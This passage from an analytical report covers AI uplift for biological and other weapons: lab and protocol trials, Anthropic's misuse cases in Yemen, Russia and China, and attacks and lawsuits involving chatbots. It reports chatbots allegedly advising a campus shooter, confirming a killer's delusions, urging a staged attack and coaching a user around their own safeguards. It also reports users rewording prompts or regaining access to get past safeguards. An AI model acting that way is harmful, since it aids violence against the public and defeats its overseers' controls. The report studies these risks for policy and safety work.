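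The figure of 4.16 is probably an odds ratio and not a simple ratio of scores, because Zhang and colleagues also report that the largest gain on any single set was about fourfold. If so, the improvement is still very large. A person who would have answered 20% of the questions correctly without AI would answer about 51% correctly with it, or roughly two and a half times as many.

The study has some weaknesses. Ten people is a small group, participants knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. But the effect is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

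### Why the two results differ

Both studies mostly used the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models don't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that a model can do most of a written task by itself. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a participant could have scored well by copying the model's answer. In a laboratory, a person has to turn the answer into a physical result, and a mistake can set the work back by days. The laboratory study's main measure also required success at three tasks, so a clear gain on one could barely change the share of people who completed all three.

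Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials for another core task. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Some participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model identify the problem. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do significantly better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which makes sense because manual work is often easier to show than to describe.

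### Trained biologists

People who already know some biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). In an early OpenAI trial with GPT-4, the accuracy of answers rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for 50 people with PhDs and by 0.25 points for 50 students, although neither gain was statistically significant.

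Anthropic ran a more demanding trial for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a virus. The virus is difficult to produce, but scientists had already published how they did it. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
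|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview also wrote significantly better protocols than six colleagues who had only the internet. The reported figure of 33 participants for this trial seems to combine 28 people with the five runs in which the model worked alone. One summary gives mean scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the internet-only group, but *Section 2*, an online digest of the system card's risk chapter, gives 0.27 for a control group. The two summaries may describe different control groups, because Anthropic's chart also includes the earlier trial, which had its own.

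Mythos Preview clearly improved the documents, but nobody wrote one that would have worked. Even the best had two critical failures, and one is enough to ruin the procedure. Cutting the average number of failures from 6.6 to 4.3 would therefore make no difference to a person who followed the instructions exactly, but it would matter to someone skilled enough to find and correct the remaining ones. The groups were small, and some worked under slightly different conditions, which may be why biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5.

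In a second trial, Anthropic gave ten biologists Mythos Preview and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders judged no plan to be both heavily improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model added detail to a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

### Newer models

Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, came closer to replacing specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using AI and had each pair design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The pairs took 16 hours, and graders estimated the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

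Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, partly because they noticed technical trade-offs that the model had missed, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they could not have completed the task without the model. Both exercises involved only a few teams and had no group without AI, so the estimate of time saved is an expert guess. Nobody tested the resulting plans in a laboratory or a field.

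Mythos 5 helped non-experts less. Five three-person teams without expertise used it to plan a biological attack. They reported moderate to high help at most stages and the least help with obtaining and producing an agent. Anthropic found critical gaps in every plan.

MCNAIR points out that Anthropic bases its conclusion about novel weapons mostly on exercises like these, in which people assess the model as lacking strategic judgement and original ideas. The automated tests are much less reassuring. On a virology test that includes images, experts average 22.1%, while Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. SecureBio still found that the model's weak judgement made human input necessary.

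In one OpenAI test meant to measure practical knowledge more directly, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and had either changed or kept off the internet. They then described realistic mistakes for a model to diagnose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 48%, or 63% after an adjustment for questions it refused. OpenAI's threshold was 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile in a group of 12. This shows that models have learned some of what scientists normally learn by experience. But these questions, like the written chemistry questions, supply details that a novice at the bench might miss.

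GPT-6 Astra failed all four current tests for "Critical", OpenAI's higher biological threshold. The tests use unpublished experimental data to check whether a model can predict, for example, how a mutation changes a protein.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra's best result | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered viral shells assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
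| Whether virus proteins allow entry into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set most of them with the help of a survey of 14 outside experts. The results suggest that it is still hard for a general-purpose model to predict how new biological designs will behave. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could help someone reproduce a known pathogen, which doesn't require a new design.

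Better tests of everyday laboratory work are starting to appear. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the charts in scientific papers leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that laboratory workers deal with. A good score would show that a model can interpret experimental data, but not that a novice could produce useful data with the model's help.

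### How much does practical skill still protect?

People who think a chatbot cannot turn a novice into a biologist usually cite tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on this argument. Their main historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to build a bomb. They argue that people can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed, and that a model can then pass it on. In conversations with three models from 2024, they obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for producing a live virus.

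The argument shows that lack of training is not an absolute barrier. But making an explosive takes different skills from growing living cells, and we cannot tell from one bomber's success how many others failed. Nobody followed the models' guidance in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people did act on a model's advice, and about 95% of the AI group failed to complete the core tasks, even with a fully equipped laboratory, free materials and eight weeks.

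That failure rate does not show that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, because the models' advice was often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND researchers found these errors when they reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. The researchers also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Some of the protection in 2025 therefore came from inaccurate advice rather than the difficulty of hands-on lab work, and that part is disappearing.

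Cell culture is the best evidence for those who doubt that tacit knowledge is a major barrier. Biologists usually learn it from a mentor, because it depends on careful technique and on recognising healthy cells by eye. More than half of the internet-only group managed it anyway, a much higher share than the researchers had expected. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills, so a person's inexperience is a poor safeguard.

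Nine of the 153 novices completed all three core tasks, five of them without any AI. Even with a 94% failure rate, some people would succeed if enough tried. However, the trial left out several of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy materials, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers also simplified some of the tasks.

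The evidence suggests that a lack of practical skill still stops most untrained people, but some of these skills are easier to learn than biologists assumed, and better advice will probably make them easier still. The need for practical skill offers the least protection against people who already have laboratory training, and none of these laboratory results cover them.

### What a decisive trial would need

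A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would need about 640 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate, if the internet-only group started from the same low rate. Giving participants more time might be cheaper. If a longer trial raised the internet-only success rate to 20%, the researchers could detect a doubling with about 160 people, roughly the number they had in 2025. They could also plan from the start to measure progress at every step, instead of turning to that measure after few people finished.

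To support the claim that AI does not help, researchers would have to state before the study how small an effect they would ignore. If AI had no effect, a study would need about 220 people per group to show convincingly that AI does not double a 6.6% success rate.

The trial should also include people with different levels of training and, within each level, randomly assign some to use AI and others to work without it. That would show whether AI mainly gives novices a new ability or mainly makes trained people faster. Participants would need enough practice to use the models well, or a partner who already could, as in Anthropic's crop exercises. They should carry out a whole project, still with harmless materials. No ethical trial could test whether they could buy dangerous materials unnoticed.

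A shortage of people who can run trials like the 2025 one is a bigger obstacle than money. That trial took four such people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some major biology benchmarks, according to a post by one of its senior authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. Most of that cost was fixed, so adding another model is cheap once participants are in place. Trials with experts would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

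A more basic problem is that a large trial takes longer than the days or few weeks AI companies usually have between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the 2025 trial was running. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using it to check whether the quicker tests predict real performance. If a trial found a serious effect, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts. It could not do that for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so for those models the trial would have to come before release.

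## What weapons work by states and armed groups has been detected on commercial AI systems?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence of weapons work on a commercial AI system. It describes six cases in which people in China, Russia and Yemen used Claude, the company's own AI system, for work related to conventional weapons, and five research projects that could have supported biological or toxin weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, only the group in Yemen test-fired a weapon, and that test seems to have failed. The company does not claim that any of the biologists meant harm.

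### Six conventional-weapons cases

Anthropic's investigators reconstructed the cases from conversations with Claude and account data. In four of them, people were developing weapons or targeting software. They already had relevant expertise and hardware, and used Claude mainly to write software and documents.

| User | Purpose | Claude's contribution | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group in northern Yemen | Guided rocket and longer-range missiles | Guidance software, simulation and troubleshooting | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
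| Freelance team in Russia | Swarm of autonomous attack drones | Core software | Ran simulations and loaded code onto real circuit boards |
| User in China, probably tied to a defence manufacturer | Weapon that intercepts torpedoes | Specification, proposal of more than 200 pages, parts of the control software | Drafted documents to win approval for the system |
| Defence researcher in China | Jamming and suppressing air defences | About 16 software modules | Produced 12 versions of the software |
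| Procurement manager in Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Supplier searches, emails and tender documents | Apparently had at least one order shipped |
| Defence intelligence writer in China | Studying foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers | Research in public sources, and briefings | Compiled a 23-page report for senior leaders |

The user working on the torpedo defence had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise each draft of the proposal. This probably saved a good deal of review time, but improving the proposal doesn't make the weapon itself more likely to work.

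The air-defence software is closer to war planning. It estimated what an opponent's radars could detect, ranked sites by priority for suppression and assigned jamming missions over several days. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases. Anthropic links this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences.

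The case adds to the limited public evidence about Chinese military AI, and it is more specific than the 2024 report about researchers adapting Llama. But both concern research, and Anthropic does not report that Chinese units used the software. The user also ran another model on an internal network, so losing access to Claude may only have inconvenienced them.

The Russian procurement manager's requests were the most ordinary. The manager sought goods ranging from solar cells to oxygen systems for aircrews, and any trading company would request price quotes in much the same way. The clearest evidence came from briefings the manager wrote with Claude for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

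### The rocket group in Yemen

Anthropic does not name the Yemeni group. Volz writes in the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context clearly points to the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. McPhillips draws the same conclusion more cautiously in the CNN article *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

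The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Only the rocket is known to have flown.

The members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

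Within hours of the test firing, the members came back to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. This is good evidence that they launched something and were disappointed with the result, but it does little to show how good the software was, since a rocket can also fail because of its motor, structure or launcher.

The group had rockets, a place to fire them and the chance to learn from a failure. It may have been short of programmers, whom a coding model can partly replace. But if the members were Houthis, they might have been able to get similar help from Iran, so it's hard to say how much Claude added.

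Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information about the threat with governments and companies. The ban cut off further help from Claude, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without it.

### The Russian drone swarm

Anthropic thinks a small team of freelancers with ties to a Russian university was behind the drone swarm, rather than a state body. The team called the swarm "DronDoc" or "Serafim". Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the team were used only for ordinary freelance work. The members said they had money from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state-backed technology funds, but Anthropic could not verify this.

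Work on the swarm began in mid-May 2026. The drones would share information, and a small language model on board would choose between attacking, observing and returning to base. The team designed the system to select targets, including people, and order detonation without a human decision. Such a drone would be a fully autonomous weapon, one of the two uses Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon.

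The team also trained an image-recognition model on combat footage from Ukraine to distinguish "enemy" from "friendly" targets, and repeatedly used a location in the Donetsk region as the strike point in demonstrations. It tested the software in simulation and on real electronics, but Anthropic does not report any flights.

Turning this work into a reliable weapon would probably be difficult, since even the best models in Anthropic's simulated tests failed against the harder targets. But those models worked alone, while this team had engineers. A swarm that often mistook civilians for soldiers would also be dangerous, and a team that did not care about such mistakes could use it sooner.

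### Five biological and toxin cases

Anthropic describes the people in the biological cases as working scientists. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could expose them to harm.

| Research | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry | Work planned at a military research institute | Classifier blocked the grant application, but Claude later edited research documents |
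| Avian influenza in mammals | Researcher with a credible institution | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox | State-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom toxins | State-supported programme with a stated medical aim | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software for designing new ones |
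| A bacterial toxin, a viral protein and other toxins | National research programme | Helped with computer redesign and progress reports |

The chikungunya project involved gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. After a classifier blocked the grant application in May, Anthropic kept investigating because of the military institute's involvement and found an AI platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude.

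Anthropic blocked the chikungunya researchers' attempts to use Claude for the grant application, but the platform's operator regained access within days of being banned, and Claude later gave editorial help with documents from the same research. Anthropic inferred from those documents that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, overstated the outcome when it reported that Anthropic had blocked all of the researchers' attempts.

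The influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan was at a very early stage, although the data suggested that the research group already had virus samples. Safeguards on the stronger models limited the researcher to Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that the help these two models gave was limited and mostly clerical.

The orthopoxvirus application came from Opus 5, a much stronger model. The classifiers let it through because the project's stated aim was to weaken the virus. The same findings could help someone trying to strengthen it, so a blocked request is not necessarily more dangerous than an approved one.

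### Why Anthropic could not tell research from weapons work

Vaccine research and weapons research may both require knowing what makes a virus dangerous. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that users don't say they want to build a biological weapon and kill everybody.

Some scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. An AI company could have read everything such a researcher wrote and found no sign of weapons work.

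Much of the evidence about purpose lies outside the conversation. In *Anthropic report* (2026), an article by the physician Céline Gounder, the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz says he would examine the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. An intelligence agency can investigate this much more easily than an AI company can.

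Anthropic acted anyway because it thought that missing a real weapons project could be far worse than wrongly closing an account. It also didn't have to prove that anyone was making a weapon, because the users had broken its rules by getting around its regional restrictions and, in some cases, by hiding their identity or the purpose of their work.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 such projects serves a weapons programme. Banning them all would also cut off 99 legitimate projects. That could still be worthwhile if the legitimate scientists can use other tools and the ban seriously delays the weapon, but a ban that lasts only a few days delays it very little. This supports checking who users are before giving them the most sensitive capabilities, an approach Anthropic now favours, more than it supports relying on bans afterwards.

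### What the toxin cases mean for chemical threats

Toxins are poisons made by living things, such as ricin from castor beans and botulinum toxin from bacteria. Both the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention cover them. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies because toxins are toxic chemicals, and its most restricted schedule lists ricin and saxitoxin.

Many toxins also have legitimate uses. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. In the 1950s and 1960s, the CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, which comes from algae found in shellfish. Scientists use it to study how nerves work.

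Searching animal venoms for painkillers is therefore a plausible medical project, but the researcher's catalogue also covered toxins that cause paralysis. Some of these are related to toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

Unlike an infectious disease, a toxin doesn't spread from person to person, so an attacker has to produce and deliver enough of it to harm each victim, as with a chemical weapon. Redesigning a toxin on a computer helps only with choosing an agent. The later obstacles to a chemical weapon remain, though a state programme is better placed than a terrorist group to overcome them.

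As Anthropic intended, its biological classifier let most of the toxin work through. The company had built it to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a new toxin designed by an expert falls outside that purpose. Developers that treat toxins purely as a biological problem may therefore miss some chemical threats.

None of Anthropic's 11 cases concerns a nerve agent or another traditional chemical weapon. Perhaps nobody tried to develop one with Claude, or perhaps Anthropic missed such work or decided not to publish it.

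### How far to trust the company's account

Only Anthropic can see the full conversations, and it does not name the countries in the biological cases. It used its own judgement to estimate how much Claude helped, with no comparison group that worked without the model. The investigators also saw only part of each project, because people do much of their work away from Claude.

Users can also mislead investigators. The person behind the torpedo proposal claimed to be an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the customer was the Chinese navy. The Russian drone team's claims about government funding could be true or could be boasting.

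Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't show how common weapons work is. A 30-day sweep of activity associated with what the company calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, which is the closest thing to a count. McPhillips describes all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic said most were ordinary civilian science. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say how many of the rest had notable potential for misuse.

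Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is on the company's risk assessment.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking vigilant. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, notes that the company planned to sell shares to the public that autumn. Anthropic also uses its threat report to accuse Chinese competitors of copying Claude. But it disclosed several unflattering facts, including that some of the Yemeni group's requests got through and that a banned operator soon returned. Anthropic's report is credible evidence that these people used Claude for the work it describes, but weaker evidence of why they did it or how much they gained.

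#### Alarm and doubt among outside experts

Two specialists who reviewed the biological findings before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense now at the Council on Strategic Risks, told Volz the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought they gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors are covertly using AI to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

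Both statements go further than the published evidence. Klein himself said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Some press coverage also overstated the evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that scientists had used the models to develop biological weapons, which Anthropic did not claim.

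Koblentz told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens are current threats to public health, he said, and the American military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. Secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but the scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought the cases could be legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

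The sceptics are right about what the evidence can prove, but their public health argument fits the virus projects better than the toxin projects. The researcher who redesigned toxins for a national programme told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Wanting better software does not explain that instruction, although a scientist might give it to protect unpublished results from rivals.

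Other critics objected to leaving these decisions to companies. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for catching and disclosing the attempts, but pointed out that it did both voluntarily. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies have to make value judgements for all of society without democratic oversight.

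### Evidence from other companies and from former fighters

Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development. OpenAI and Google have published more about hacking and influence operations. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025) is about accounts tied to Chinese hacking groups, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the use of AI for reconnaissance, deception and malware.

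OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive capabilities from its models. Most of Anthropic's conventional-weapons cases fit this description. The Yemeni group may be an exception, because it used Claude for work it might not have had enough engineers to do.

Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy studied armed groups' use of AI through 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, Boko Haram's factions have dedicated AI units and use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to plan attacks, maintain weapons and build more powerful explosive devices.

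In *The handler was the app*, Ingram calls Juelich's study the first field evidence that a terrorist organisation has made frontier AI part of its operations. Most of the use it describes dates from 2024, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that AI companies say their safeguards have improved significantly since then. Former members can exaggerate or misremember, and an interview can't establish exactly what a chatbot told them. But former members can describe what the group did with the advice, which company logs seldom show.

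The most serious public account of weapons-related requests at OpenAI came from an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*. It was published on 25 July 2026, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some received step-by-step guides that employees thought high school biology students could follow.

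These reports do not link the users to states or armed groups, or establish that anyone acted on the answers. The requests still show that interest in such weapons extends well beyond the state-linked scientists in Anthropic's cases.

OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. A question about how to make a poison would rarely meet that standard by itself.

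## Has AI played a part in attacks by individuals?

Several people have used chatbots while preparing to kill, but there is no publicly known case of a completed chemical or biological attack that depended on AI. In the documented cases, the weapons were mostly explosives, guns or prescription drugs, and a search engine could have answered many of the questions people asked the chatbots. The closest case to a chemical attack is a series of poisonings in Seoul, where the killer had already drugged one man before she asked ChatGPT whether sleeping pills could be fatal.

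### Two bombings in 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Fortune, 2025). He had also asked how to acquire and use explosive materials (*Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?*, Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). The local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a device (The News International).

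OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained information already public on the internet and came with warnings against harmful or illegal activity. The sheriff's statement is good evidence that Livelsberger used the model in his planning, but not that he needed it. A Special Forces soldier has other ways to learn about explosives, and anyone can look up a state's fireworks law. Experts who spoke to the Review-Journal disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a reason for concern.

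On 17 May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and sending four bystanders to hospital. According to the Long Beach Post, prosecutors say records from an AI chat application show he had researched how to make powerful explosives. This does not establish how useful the application's answers were.

Bartkus also had human help. The U.S. Department of Justice charged Daniel Park, of Washington State, with providing material support, and an FBI official cited his "contribution to the destructive device". Three days after the AI research, Park came to stay with Bartkus, and over about two weeks the two men were "running experiments" in Bartkus's garage, according to the complaint. A partner and time to experiment probably mattered much more than the AI chat. Park died in custody in June 2025, so no jury heard the evidence.

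### Shootings in Florida and British Columbia

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, ChatGPT had advised Phoenix Ikner, a student there, on where and when he would find the most potential victims, which gun and ammunition to use, and whether the gun would be useful at short range. This alleged advice is closer to planning an attack than anything police described in Las Vegas.

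OpenAI says the model gave factual answers that were available "broadly across public sources" and did not encourage anything illegal. Most students know when their campus is busy, and facts about ammunition are easy to find. Getting all of this from one source may still have made planning easier, but there is no public evidence that Ikner would have done less harm without the model.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help over 500 times, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying TechCrunch's reporting. These totals don't show how many prompts ChatGPT answered, and she was presumably getting something from the conversations,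 since she continued them despite the refusals.

Mother Jones magazine reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and get information about violent scenarios, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. OpenAI accuses the people suing it of quoting her chats selectively. It also disputes that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get, and says she complained about those updates after a series of cautious answers.

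Even if the refusals worked in her case, they don't work reliably. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) describes how federal investigators posing as ordinary users got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid.

### Poisons and toxins

The evidence is best for the Seoul case because a court has ruled on it. On 27 August 2026, the court sentenced Kim So-young, 20, to life in prison for murdering two men and injuring three others with drinks containing sedatives, according to The Korea Times' *Woman sentenced to life imprisonment for killing 2 men with laced drinks* (2026).

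The judgment includes some of Kim's conversations with ChatGPT, which Financial News' *Can taking too many sleeping pills kill you?* (2026) summarises. After one victim went to hospital in December 2025, Kim asked whether the drugs would show up in a test. In January, before meeting another man, she asked whether too many sleeping pills could kill a person, and ChatGPT's answer was that in the worst case they could. She also asked about the sentence for manslaughter. That day she left the man unconscious in a motel, and he died.

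ChatGPT gave Kim the same warning that patients get with their pills, and a model that refused to give it would endanger people who ask for legitimate reasons. She had also already used the method. The exchange mattered most at the trial, where she claimed she had only wanted to put the men to sleep. The court treated the chats as key evidence of how she had learned that the drugs could kill. Kim and the prosecutors, who had sought the death penalty, have appealed.

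A case in Charlotte, North Carolina, involves more serious claims about the model but much weaker proof. James Gates fell ill in July 2025 after having soft drinks at home. Z93.3's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that he later found a handwritten note from his estranged wife that listed prescription drugs, some marked "lethal", and included reminders to "clear all conversations" and log out of ChatGPT. Police found evidence that she had used ChatGPT to research lethal drug combinations.

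In a lawsuit against OpenAI, Gates alleges that ChatGPT worked out doses, suggested ways to hide the crime and named local shops. If the full logs confirm this, the model gave his wife help fitted to her situation and did more than repeat public facts. But prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 because they could not prove an "overt act" and had little physical or medical evidence. Her intent is also unclear, since the lawsuit describes a plan to kill, while the 2025 arrest warrant, as quoted by The Independent, mentions an intention to cause "a black out condition or incapacitation". Nobody has proved that she poisoned him, so the case cannot show that a chatbot's advice made a poisoning succeed.

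The clearest link between a chatbot and a toxin plot comes from India. In November 2025, police in Gujarat broke up a cell that was allegedly trying to make ricin for mass poisonings under the direction of Islamic State's Khorasan branch. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an assessment by the firm Indago Technologies that the main suspect, a doctor, had used search engines and at least one chatbot to research materials and suppliers. He had not isolated the toxin when police stopped him.

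The chatbot claim rests on a private company's report, and the doctor also had medical training and ordinary search engines, so the model's contribution may have been small. Its answers did not enable him to complete production. Alexe also cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, long before chatbots were available. None caused mass casualties, because the perpetrators generally produced crude and very impure preparations.

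### When the company reports the user

In June 2026, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer because OpenAI had reported his ChatGPT messages to the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. Teletica's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026), which reprints a BBC investigation, describes nearly two months of messages in which he wrote about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking other people. Investigators say he also researched toxic substances, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards. Police found four bottles of unidentified substances at his home.

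The farmer spent 54 days in custody before the authorities released him because of delays in the investigation. As of mid-September, prosecutors had not charged him. He denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Brazilian law normally counts a crime as committed only once a person starts to carry it out, so the case depends heavily on tests of the bottles and on whether his phone contains evidence that he contacted a hired killer, as he allegedly told ChatGPT he had. It is unclear whether OpenAI's report protected the child from an attack or led to the jailing of a man who was only fantasizing.

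In a Florida case with a clearer result, a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him. He received eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. As far as is known, the chats in both cases helped the police more than they helped the suspect.

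### The lawsuits

By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users and other people, including 30 new ones about Tumbler Ridge (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). No court appears to have decided whether an AI company is liable for a user's attack yet.

| Case | Main claims | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooting (OpenAI) | Negligence, aiding and abetting, failure to alert police | OpenAI asked federal courts to dismiss the suits on 7 December 2026 |
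| Florida State shooting (OpenAI) | Unsafe product, failure to prevent the attack | OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss at least one suit |
| Alleged Charlotte poisoning (OpenAI) | Inadequate safeguards | Gates sued in November 2026 |
| Killing in Connecticut (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Wrongful death, after the model confirmed the killer's delusions | The victim's estate sued in December 2025 |
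| Planned attack near Miami airport (Google) | Wrongful death, after the model urged a man to stage an attack | The suit became public in March 2026 |

#### Defective product or careless company

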